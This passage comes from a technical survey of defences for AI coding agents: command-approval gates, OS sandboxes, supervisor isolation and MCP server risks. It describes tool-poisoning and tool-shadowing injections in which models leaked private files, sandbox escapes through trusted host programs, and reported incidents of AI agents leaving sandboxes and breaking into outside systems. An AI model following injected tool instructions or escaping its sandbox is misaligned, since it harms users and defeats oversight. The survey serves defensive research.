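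The effect-containment theorem applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. It guarantees that these programs start no others, except helpers named in trusted configuration. It also guarantees that, apart from what those helpers write, the plan changes only approved redirection targets, temporary files used in sorting, and an index file that some Git commands refresh.

This result depends on two assumptions. First, the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the workspace, while the user's environment variables, the machine's configuration and the installed programs are trustworthy. Second, when given permitted arguments, each specified program writes only the files and starts only the programs that its specification implies, and it parses its options the way ShellPlan does.

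The most important assumption is the one about program behavior, which is an empirical claim about software that other people wrote and may change. In Li's tests of this assumption, ShellPlan matched the real programs on whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value, after an earlier round had found nine mismatches. Li also ran Git 765 times with the permitted configuration settings, and no foreign program started.

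Li also audited ShellPlan's own code in three rounds. The first two found 14 security faults in total, and the third found one more. In that last fault, ShellPlan failed to recognize version-control data reached through symbolic links and allowed writes to it. A proof about a design does not rule out such errors in the code or in its model of the file system.

### Attacks blocked and work lost

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases in Li's six static test suites. The cases are less varied than that total suggests, because 2,685 are automatic mutations and Li did not remove duplicates across suites. Only 33 of the 4,174 cases replay published advisories.

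Li then compared four arrangements in live runs with ten models. Each model received nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones. No person was present to answer questions, so a command that ShellPlan would have referred to the user failed, and the agent could try another approach.

| Gate | Attack runs that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks finished (of 100) | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
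| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's rule-based checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Remote language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

No attacks succeeded in 90 runs, which puts the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for ShellPlan's failure rate on such tasks at 4.1%. No attacks succeeded in a further 250 runs designed around evasion either, compared with 146 successes without a gate.

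ShellPlan reduced task completion mainly for weaker models. The six frontier models finished 56 of their 60 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without it, while the four smaller models finished 18 of 40 with it and 33 without it. Four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. The frontier models usually found another way to do these, and they finished all 36 of their ordinary development tasks. So a capable model often needs only another attempt after a refusal, while a smaller one is more likely to give up or run out of turns.

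ShellPlan also improves on the trade-off Li found in existing gates between missed attacks and needless questions. On the same commands, it asked about 12 of the 161 harmless ones (7.5%), less than half the rate of the two strictest vendor checkers. It wrongly allowed none of the other 316.

ShellPlan's coverage varied sharply between two collections of recorded agent sessions that Li replayed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. On sessions from the open-source agent OpenHands, it admitted none of 108, because every command began by changing the working directory, which ShellPlan does not support. This missing support and the lack of a specification for a line-numbering program caused 198 of the 221 refusals across both collections. Li considers both problems fixable, by having the compiler track the working directory and by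 adding the specification.

Human-written commands were harder for ShellPlan, which admitted only 434 of 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection that pairs shell commands with English descriptions. One admitted command gave a different answer than it does in Bash, because ShellPlan passed no input to a nested command that should have received some. Li had predicted in a registered protocol that no such mismatch would occur. The error damaged no files, but an agent could act on a wrong answer.

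Wider coverage needs more specifications, which people have found laborious to write. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to two features of Unix programs. Each program receives its arguments as an untyped list of strings and checks them in its own way, and the number of possible behaviors can grow exponentially with the number of options. The paper's system uses a language model to extract a program's argument syntax from its documentation, then runs the program with many combinations of arguments and files and records what the program does. It produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 programs.

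That suggests ShellPlan's list could grow well beyond 20 utilities, but a security gate must meet a higher standard. Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca for tools that speed up scripts or find bugs in them. It normally tries at most four options at once and ignores environment variables. Those limits suit scripts written in good faith, since almost all the real commands the team examined used four options or fewer. An attacker could deliberately add a fifth option, so a gate would have to refuse every combination that Caruca had not tried.

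### Programs that run project code

Some programs cannot have a useful specification of this kind because they exist to run other code. For a coding agent, the most important example is the test runner, which it typically uses to check its edits to a program.

The command that runs pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, shows little of what will execute. According to pytest's *Writing plugins*, pytest starts by loading certain files from the project's test directories, along with any plugins those files name. These files and plugins are Python code, so code from the project can run before the first test begins. A test command therefore has the same weakness as the build command in Wu and colleagues' example.

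Li places such programs outside the effect-containment theorem. A user can still allow them, and ShellPlan then marks them as unspecified. The single-interpretation theorem still holds, so the shell cannot add a command that nobody approved, but nothing limits what the approved test runner does.

Li measured the consequence by replaying the SWE-bench sessions under a read-only policy that also permitted pytest. ShellPlan admitted 398 commands, of which 44 had effects the policy prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs. The number of commands with prohibited effects was 46 of 390 for Codex and 48 of 400 for Gemini CLI. ShellPlan's advantage over ordinary gates almost disappeared once the policy permitted a test runner. These were normal coding sessions, so most of the effects were presumably harmless by-products such as cached results.

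The problem grows when the agent can also edit files. An agent that is allowed to edit a test and run it can run any code the user's account can run. Neither permission looks dangerous alone, and a gate that approves each step separately will not detect the combination.

Code editors face a similar problem when a user opens a stranger's project. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* notes that a project's task definitions are part of its shared source code and can run scripts and programs. The editor therefore asks whether the user trusts the folder before it runs or even lists the tasks. This helps with a project of unknown origin but does less for an agent, because the user usually trusts the folder at the start and the agent changes its contents afterwards. Joshi records a related gap in hooks, which are programs that an agent's software runs automatically at set moments. The software can tie the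 user's trust to a fingerprint of the hook's configuration, but the fingerprint does not cover the scripts that the configuration names, so someone can change those scripts later without triggering a new trust prompt.

A project's code can run even before the model issues a command to check. Li found that when Codex started in an untrusted folder, it called Git to get the repository's status, and Git then ran, outside the sandbox, a program named in the repository's configuration. This happened before the model's first turn, so checking the model's commands could not have prevented it. Li had to change how Codex itself started Git.

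### A gate that judges typed actions

ShellPlan is built for the command strings that agents already produce. Jing's gate can also take structured requests, in which the agent names an operation from a fixed vocabulary and gives full file paths and typed arguments. With these requests, no component has to parse shell syntax, but someone must adapt the agent to produce them and define each operation in advance.

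The gate examines a record that contains the operation (the verb) and the things it acts on (the operands). For each path, the record also gives the zone it resolves to, such as the working area, a protected area or an area that only the administrator may change. The gate follows symbolic links before it decides on the zone, so a path that appears to be in the working area but leads to a protected area is treated as protected. If the action names a program by its path, the record also contains a fingerprint of the program file's contents. The gate can use the fingerprint to recognize a renamed copy of a program, but only if someone maintains a list of known programs to compare it with.

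For the line count, the record would name `wc` as the verb and the notes file as its operand, with a zone in the working area. Seven rules then return allow, ask or deny. An approval creates a single-use credential tied to the exact arguments, files and contents that the gate examined, so it doesn't cover anything changed between the check and the run. Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates an earlier Windows version in which the approval covered only the description of the action. In two of seven tests, a script changed after approval deleted a decoy file. Once the approval covered the script's exact bytes, the changed script didn't run in any of the seven tests.

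The gate also accepts ordinary command strings, but for these it still depends partly on shell syntax. A separate component, the realiser, turns each string into a record. It marks pipelines and nested commands as undecidable, but it is still a parser and can fail. A broken command once produced a record with no arguments, which left the gate with nothing to deny. Jing changed the realiser to reject such input. In the tests that ran real scripts, Bash still executed the original text after the gate had checked it, so the realiser and Bash again each parsed the same text.

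### How well the typed gate performed

The gate gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test table, both with and without a declaration of which files the action was supposed to affect. Because a set of rules can fit its own tests, Jing also made 50 deliberate changes to the decision procedure to see whether the tests would detect them. They detected 46. Three of the four undetected changes revealed situations that the tests never covered, such as a declared path that passes through a symbolic link. Whether the tests detected the fourth depended on which files were on the test machine.

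The gate did worse in a larger check. Jing translated 216 cases from the earlier Windows benchmark to Linux, and the gate allowed 30 actions that it should have denied under the original expectations. Jing had predicted none. Twenty of the 30 came from translation problems, but ten reflected a real difference. The Windows rules protected certain directories by name, whereas the Linux gate judges by zone and gives no special protection to a version-control directory inside the working area. This matters because files in such a directory can name programs to run, as Li's work on Git shows.

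Jing also tested the gate with real execution, using 57 scripts that it was meant to deny and eight harmless ones. Without the gate, 25 of the 57 had a forbidden effect. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts ran. This is good evidence that the gate prevents forbidden effects in practice, but the samples are small, and Jing wrote the rules, the cases and the deliberate changes, so all three may overlook the same problems.

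Typed input also does not guarantee a correct policy. In Jing's Windows benchmark, a version that accepted only structured requests still allowed four of 18 attacks. The complete set of policy checks, which took both kinds of input, reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The 7.7% figure comes largely from a model of the sandbox's behavior, but tests with the real sandbox gave a similar overall rate.

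### What the typed gate cannot see

Jing's gate checks statements one at a time and carries no state between them. If one statement changes where the system looks for programs, the gate ignores the change when it checks a bare program name in the next. ShellPlan is stricter about state, blocking directory changes and letting a command set only a few harmless variables, which is why it admitted none of the OpenHands steps. To track state, a gate would need to predict how each statement changes the conditions for the next, and neither design does this in general.

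Scripts pose the same problem as test runners. Jing had to give the gate the full text of each script, because the command that starts a script shows only its path. This works when the script contains shell commands that the realiser can read, but a project's tests are usually in another language, which it can't read.

The gate also represents only files, paths and programs. A network request has no file as its target, yet it can send private data to a stranger. Jing's original rule sent every action without a file target to a person for review, so the gate could stop a request it could not interpret. The rule also caught a deletion whose target the realiser had failed to extract, which the gate began to allow when Jing relaxed the rule for commands that only print text. Jing then added a condition that keeps the review whenever an argument looks as if it might contain a path.

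## Operating-system sandboxes around agents

The operating system enforces a sandbox's rules on the running process, so they apply however the model worded the command and whatever code the command starts. A sandbox therefore limits a test runner, whereas a checked plan or typed action does not, because the runner's effects come from project code that the gate does not read.

### Rules for a running process

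A program can compute freely in its own memory, but it needs the kernel, the central part of the operating system, for nearly everything else, such as opening a file, connecting to another machine or starting a program. It makes these requests through system calls, which the kernel normally checks against the rights of the user's account. A sandbox adds narrower rules for one process and every process it starts.

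An operating-system sandbox avoids the main difficulty with denylists. Every command that can read a file must open it through the kernel, so one rule on that file keeps all of them from reading it, including commands installed later.

File rules list the directories that a process may read or write. The Linux kernel feature Landlock lets a program without administrator rights place such limits on itself and its child processes. The Linux tool bubblewrap gives a process a view of the file system that contains only selected directories. macOS has a built-in sandboxing framework called Seatbelt.

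Network rules are harder to write. The kernel can block every connection, or every connection except those to certain ports, but it identifies destinations by numeric address, and people want to allow websites by name. A common solution is to block all network access except a route to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested site and makes the connection itself. If it can also read the request, it can apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads but not uploads. It can read encrypted requests only if the confined program accepts a certificate issued by the proxy.

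System-call filters block system calls that the program should never need, which also leaves an attacker less of the kernel to search for bugs. Linux's version, seccomp, can check which call a program makes and the numbers it passes, but it can't read a file's path, because the program passes only the path's location in memory. Designers therefore combine these filters with rules that restrict file access.

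A sandbox reduces a program's ambient authority but does not remove it. The program still opens files by name, and it can open any file in the permitted area regardless of who suggested the name. A sandboxed agent can therefore still be a confused deputy, but it has less authority to misuse.

### What different sandboxes share with the host

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts isolation methods by where the security boundary lies. This puts process sandboxes and containers in one group, because both use the host's kernel. The table separates them because they differ in how much else they share with the host.

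| Type | Examples | Shared with the host | Where a fault could allow an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Landlock, Seatbelt, bubblewrap | The kernel and any files the rules leave accessible | The kernel or the rules |
| Container | Docker | The kernel, though the container has its own set of system files | The kernel or the container software |
| Virtual machine | Firecracker, QEMU | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | That program or the hardware |
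| Language runtime | WebAssembly runtimes, the Java virtual machine | The process that contains the runtime, and its kernel | The runtime |

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the program that runs the machine. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Google's gVisor falls between a container and a virtual machine. It runs a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the confined program and the real kernel. A language runtime confines only code written for it, so it can confine a plugin but not the ordinary programs that a shell command starts.

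Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against them, because the ranking depends on the attacker. Any deliberate opening in the boundary also weakens it. For example, a virtual machine that shares the project folder with the host protects that folder no better than a process sandbox that allows writes to it.

Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start, which matters for an agent that may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give rough startup times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. They timed only Docker and Sandlock in their own experiments, so the other figures are only a guide.

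### Sandlock's fixed rules and run-time decisions

Sandlock is a Linux process sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so reliably. Some rules are known before the program starts, such as which directories it may write to, which ports it may use and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock passes these rules to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them from then on.

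Other decisions depend on values known only at run time, such as the address the program tries to reach or the arguments it passes to another program. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it or carries it out itself.

The supervisor has to avoid a version of the double reading that Li found in approval gates. If it checks a value in the program's memory and then lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. For network connections, Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection. When a program starts another program, the kernel has to read the arguments a second time, so Sandlock first freezes every process and thread that could change them, and refuses the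 call if it can't.

Sandlock also looks up each permitted site's address once, at the start, and keeps it, so an attacker gains nothing by later pointing the site's name at a different machine.

The software that runs the agent can attach its own function to the paused calls and use it to tighten the rules partway through. For example, installing a project's packages needs the network, but running its tests often does not, so the function can withdraw network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a hint about what it does, because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. The protection comes from the kernel rules that the function tightens.

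Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them. Discarding them is much like restoring a snapshot in Caper, but it can't take back anything already sent over the network. Sandlock can also connect several programs in a pipeline and give each its own rules. For example, one program might read private data without network access, while the next has network access but can't open the private files.

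The pipeline is a response to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent has access to private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Sandlock controls what each stage can reach, but not what that stage passes to the next. A compromised first stage could send private data down the pipe, so whoever divides up the task still has to decide what data may pass between stages.

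#### Speed and security tests

On an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. The same test took about 44 times as long in Docker. The database server Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as outside it, within measurement noise, but reached about 76% of that speed in Docker.

The supervisor noticeably slows communication when it has to handle every network message. The median round trip for a small message between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That delay would hardly matter to an agent, whose calls to a model take at least a tenth of a second.

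Wang and Zheng ran ten security checks on Sandlock, and it passed all ten. It refused connections to unlisted hosts, refused reads and writes outside the permitted directories, enforced its process and memory limits, and allowed the permitted actions. The checks show that the rules work on ordinary requests, but none tested an attack on Sandlock itself. Sandlock's protection also depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaws. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from different customers on one machine.

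Sandlock could also restrict third-party tools. A long-running MCP server could start each tool call as a separate process with its own rules, so a tool for searching documents, for example, would not have permission to change them.

### A supervisor the agent cannot reach

A supervisor is useful only if the agent can't alter it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw and three similar agents. They found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input, so an attacker who gains control of the input-handling code could also interfere with the file-access checks.

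Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running and managing agents, puts the two in separate places. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how it handles a network connection:

1. The agent asks to open a connection. A seccomp filter intercepts the call and passes it to a broker, a small program inside the sandbox.
2. The broker forwards the request to a supervisor, which runs somewhere else, such as in a second container.
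3. The supervisor checks the request against the user's network policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the real connection, adds any credentials the request needs and relays the data.

An outer barrier blocks every network route from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. An agent that took over the broker could send false requests to the supervisor, but it could not connect to the network directly.

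In OpenShell's usual setup, host software keeps the agent and the supervisor apart, so an agent that breaks out to the host could also reach the supervisor. Airlock runs them in separate virtual machines, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine has a link to the supervisor's machine but no other usable network or disk. Even if the agent takes over its own machine's kernel, each file and network request still goes through the supervisor's checks.

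The supervisor also keeps the real credentials. The agent receives placeholders, and the supervisor replaces them with the real values in requests to approved sites. This stops the agent from copying a key out of its memory, though a carelessly built site could still repeat the key in a reply. Placeholders don't stop the agent from asking the supervisor to use the key for a harmful request that the policy allows, which would make the supervisor a confused deputy. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of permitted services from their guarantees.

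They compared Airlock with OpenShell running in a single protected virtual machine, using twelve agent tasks with six runs of each.

| Average per task | OpenShell in one virtual machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Local processing | 15.5 s | 20.7 s (33% more) |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s (7% more) |

The whole task slowed less because model calls took more than 70% of the time. These figures exclude the overhead of OpenShell, which both arrangements use. They are also estimates, because no processor with the necessary Arm security features was on sale and the team had to imitate them on a development board.

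Airlock can also record the agent's actions in an outside log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection starts only after the log has recorded it, so an agent that later broke into the supervisor could not erase that record. The log raised the average task time to 95.0 seconds.

Abdollahi and colleagues analyzed Airlock's security but did not report any attempts to break it. Their security argument holds only if the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's virtual machine are all sound. It also does not rule out some hidden channels. For example, an agent could signal to a malicious host through the timing of its operations.

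### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis built SideKernel for macOS in response to a survey of why people don't use sandboxes. Of 80 respondents, 68 used AI coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 (38.2%) ran them in an isolated environment, while 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. Of the 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 did not know of a good option, and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

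The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited through personal contacts, a startup community and Georgia Tech forums, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore expects the rate of sandbox use among all users to be lower. But the survey may have undercounted sandbox users. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox explained that their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough, and 26 of the 68 used Codex, which has a sandbox on by default.

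Current and former sandbox users complained most often about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host. SideKernel, which runs the agent in a microVM, tries to remove these obstacles. It automatically opens the current project folder in the microVM, keeps installed software between sessions if the user saves it, and makes any network port that a program opens in the microVM available on the host.

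Some of these conveniences weaken the isolation. Prasakis accepts that an agent can destroy anything in the shared folder and that a malicious one could offer a harmful service on a forwarded port. A switch can block all outside traffic except to the Claude model, and restoring the traffic requires the user's approval. SideKernel cannot yet make exceptions for a chosen list of other sites.

Prasakis, who developed SideKernel, compared it with four other products on 23 yes-or-no tests of useful features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis chose the tests, which did not measure how well the products resist attack. Prasakis also did not measure SideKernel's overhead, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

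### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

If few users set up a sandbox themselves, a product's default settings matter a great deal. Claude Code and Codex have different defaults, according to Anthropic's October 2026 sandbox documentation and the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
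| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The working folder, a temporary directory and folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes the current folder and temporary directories |
| Which sites can they reach? | None at first, with approval needed for each new one | None, because network access is off |
| Does it work directly on Windows? | No, only through Windows Subsystem for Linux | Yes |

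Codex's defaults are closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The sandbox is on by default, and Codex recommends read-only access in folders without version control. But if a user turns on network access for commands, that access is unrestricted unless the user also turns on a separate filter. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal settings, which allow only the read-only and workspace-writing modes and so prevent running without a sandbox.

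By default, commands run in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to protect, so users have to name them or block reading outside the project.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file tools follow its permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. A user who blocks shell commands from reaching certain files may therefore leave those files open to a third-party tool. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox or container, so that one boundary covers shell commands, file tools and MCP servers.

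A sandbox can also reduce the approval fatigue described earlier. Claude Code has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. But some commands don't work in a sandbox, and by default the agent can request to rerun a failed command outside it. Depending on the user's settings, the request goes to a person or a second model for review, or the command runs without review.

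An allow rule that matches the command also approves this second attempt, so the text of a command can again determine whether the sandbox applies. Li found the same problem in an agent where an allow rule switched off the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries. They can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against listing a command that runs project files, because the agent could edit such a file and then run it with the user's full access.

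### One project folder and one website

Suppose a developer lets an agent's commands write only in the project folder and connect only to the website that hosts the project's code. The commands can read the rest of the computer, as in Claude Code's defaults. These rules stop a misled agent from deleting the developer's photographs, installing a program that starts at login or connecting directly to an attacker's server. Several kinds of harm are still possible:

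- **Lost work.** The agent can delete or corrupt anything it may write to in the folder, including changes that exist nowhere else.
- **Leaked files.** The website stores material for many people, possibly including the attacker. An agent that can upload there might send it a private file from anywhere on the computer.
- **Planted code.** The agent can alter the program or its tests. The changed code would have the developer's full authority if the developer later ran it outside the sandbox.
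- **Changes to other projects.** If the agent can use the developer's access token, it can alter any project on the site that the token covers.
- **More injected instructions.** Strangers can write much of what the agent reads on the site.
- **False reports.** The agent can claim that it fixed a fault or that the tests passed.

Anthropic gives a similar warning about leaks and names GitHub as a site too broad to allow without care. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the site name that the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a hostile program might reach a site that is not allowed. Anthropic's remedy is a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

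The developer can reduce most of these risks. Blocking reads outside the project protects private files there, though not the project itself. Sandlock's rules for web requests could allow downloads from one project's address on the site and refuse uploads. Backing up the work elsewhere before the agent starts lets the developer recover deleted files, and running the changed code in a sandbox limits what planted code can do. The developer still has to check separately whether the agent's reports are true.

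File and network rules also depend on each other. An agent can send out any file it can read if there are no network rules. Without file rules, it can change a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program to reach the network. A developer who relaxes one set of rules therefore has to check whether the other still works.

### Causes of the failures published in 2026

Sandbox failures published in 2026 had several causes. The most common among coding agents was that a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written inside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports this cause for almost every escape that the security company Pillar found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The flaw that Li found in how Codex started Git has a similar cause.

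The remedy is to treat everything the agent can write as untrusted, including settings that look like plain data. Claude Code and Codex both prevent sandboxed commands from changing certain files in the project folder, such as the agent's own settings and the version-control files that can specify programs to run. Such a list has the weakness Hardy saw in protecting files by name. Running the outside program in the sandbox too is a more general solution but less convenient. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had issued patches, while Google had downgraded the two findings about its products.

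A faulty network filter caused another failure. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an agent send data out through an approved server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's machine directly, so the filter treated the connection as permitted. In October, AIR said that Vercel needed time to work out a patch. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out. Until a filter is repaired, the best protection is to keep secrets out of the sandbox so that the agent cannot read and leak them.

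A sandbox can also fail because its isolation has flaws. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent used a chain of vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox, reach the internet and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fixing such flaws quickly helps, and so does a second boundary that does not depend on the first. Airlock adds such a boundary by keeping its network policy outside the agent's virtual machine.

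A sandbox can also fail because someone set it up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which a misconfiguration left systems connected to the internet and Claude models, told they were in a simulation, broke into real outside systems. An operator can guard against this by trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before each run and cancelling the run if it succeeds.

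The software should also refuse to run when it can't provide the protection a user asked for. Sandlock does this on versions of Linux that lack the features it needs. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, but a setting makes it exit instead.

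## What surveys of MCP servers have found

An MCP server may run outside the agent's sandbox, as in Claude Code, so the danger it poses depends on what it contains. Since 2025, researchers have scanned thousands of servers for flaws. Published rates of flawed servers range from under 2% to about 60%, largely because the surveys counted different things.

### From a registry to a host

People usually find servers through a registry, which here means a public directory of MCP servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied six registries and four hosts. Two of the registries store the servers' files. The other four mainly hold links, over 99% of which lead to GitHub. A server gets from there to the model in three steps:

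1. The user adds an entry to the host's configuration, often by copying an example. For a local server, the entry gives a command and its arguments. For a remote server, it gives a web address.
2. The host runs the command or connects to the address, and asks the server for its tools.
3. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameters. The host puts these in the model's input, together with the tools of every other connected server.

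To use an MCP server, a user has to trust its publisher, launch configuration, tool descriptions and code. A malicious launch command can do damage before the model has read anything, because it starts a program under the user's account. A malicious tool description acts by influencing the model, so it can cause harm even if the server's code has no flaws. Flawed code can let an attacker misuse a server even if its publisher meant well.

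Registries did little to check publishers. Li and Gao found 212 dead entries whose GitHub account names were free for anyone to claim. Another 304 entries worked only because GitHub redirected visitors from an account's old name, which a stranger could also claim. Anyone who claimed one of these names could put a different server behind an entry that users already trusted. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an added prefix or suffix. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Such similar names make it easy to install the wrong package, although most of the maintainers may be honest. Li and Gao counted opportunities for attack and did not report any actual takeovers.

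### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection that places instructions in a tool's description for the model to follow. The model reads the description as soon as the server is connected, even if it never calls the tool.

In one of Li and Gao's demonstrations, a tool for adding two numbers had an extra text parameter. The tool's description included an instruction to read a private file and put its contents in that parameter. The model read the file with the host's own file-reading tool and sent the contents to the adding tool's server. The server had no access to the file, but the agent did and acted as the server's confused deputy.

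A poisoned description can also change how the model uses a different server's tools, which Li and Gao call tool shadowing. In their test, a tool description on one server made the model send the user's email to the wrong recipient through another, legitimate server. The malicious tool never ran, so a sandbox around its server would not have prevented this.

Li and Gao tried these attacks on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, with up to three models each and five runs per combination. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro misused the host's built-in tools in every run with a poisoned description. GPT-4o did so in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the host. Gemini's visible reasoning sometimes described the instructions as abnormal, but the model followed them anyway. The results show that the attack is feasible, but they are weak evidence of current success rates because the samples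 were small and the models date from 2025.

False error messages from a tool worked even more often than poisoned descriptions. They are also harder to notice in advance, because they don't appear in the tool descriptions a user can read before connecting a server.

The hosts added little protection of their own. Most ran whatever tool call the model returned. Claude Desktop blocked some calls, but in other cases it displayed a refusal and ran the tool anyway. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers classified a report of this behavior as a functional issue.

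### Servers that change after approval

Users who review a server's code and descriptions approve only the version they read. In what security researchers call a "rug pull", a server is harmless until people trust it and then becomes malicious. Whenever a host restarts, it fetches the server's current descriptions, and Li and Gao found that hosts did not validate the new text. Some launch commands also download the newest version of the server every time they run.

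*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change. It covered all 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Just over half of these (51.1%) had changed their registry description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same. Most often, the publisher had rewritten the description.

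The most worrying change was that 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. The protocol would not notify a user who had already installed such a server. Kraishan believes that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry does not store tool definitions, so these figures don't measure how often the text that a model reads has changed. Kraishan found that the typical server that changed did so on the day it was first published, and concluded that a review at installation soon goes out of date. But many first-day changes probably happened before anyone had installed the server, so the figures may overstate the risk to users.

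Kraishan proposes that the host record a fingerprint of the package and the remote address at first use, and ask the user for approval again if either changes. This works well for local servers. But the publisher of a remote server can replace its code without changing the address, so the host would also need to compare the tool descriptions with the ones the user approved. Even then, it could not detect a change in a tool's behavior if the description stayed the same.

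### Five surveys and their denominators

Three other surveys looked for flaws in different ways. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, checked GitHub projects with a general code scanner and a sample of them with a scanner for tool poisoning. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, from the security company Trend Micro, matched an audit by language models with information from four server directories. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent test requests to servers running on the public internet.

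| Survey | What it examined for flaws | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 projects with at least ten GitHub stars | General code scanner | 42 flawed (7.2%) |
| Hasan and colleagues | 73 of those projects | Scanner for tool poisoning | 4 suspected cases (5.5%) |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four of the six registries | Code scanner and a search for suspicious wording | 833 flawed, 18 with suspicious descriptions |
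| TrendAI | 9,695 projects | Audit by language models | 5,832 flagged (60.2%) |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers with available code | Pattern matching | 11.1% with a serious finding, about 7.6% after correction |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Test requests | 68 reportable flaws, 91.8% of servers without OAuth |

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers but dropped every project with fewer than ten stars before scanning, so the first two rates are shares of a smaller group. Their abstract puts the rates beside the 1,899 figure, and other writers often quote them as shares of all 1,899 servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this error. It matters most for tool poisoning, because four cases in 73 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

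The lowest rate, 1.2%, comes from a similar mistake, dividing Li and Gao's 833 flawed servers by all 67,057 in their collection. They did not scan the servers from npm and Smithery, the two registries that store files. Their own rates for the other four registries range from 1.2% to 4.4%. The 833 may also include duplicates, since some registry entries point to the same project.

#### Missing authentication

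The 60% figure counts missing authentication as a flaw. Of the 5,832 projects that TrendAI's audit flagged, 3,573 had no other problem. TrendAI did not consider missing authentication alarming enough on its own, so it excluded those projects, which left 2,259, or 23.3% of all projects audited.

That exclusion is reasonable for a local server that exchanges messages only with the host that started it, but a server on the public internet without authentication accepts calls from anyone. Kraishan counted such exposure as a serious flaw, and it made up most of that survey's total.

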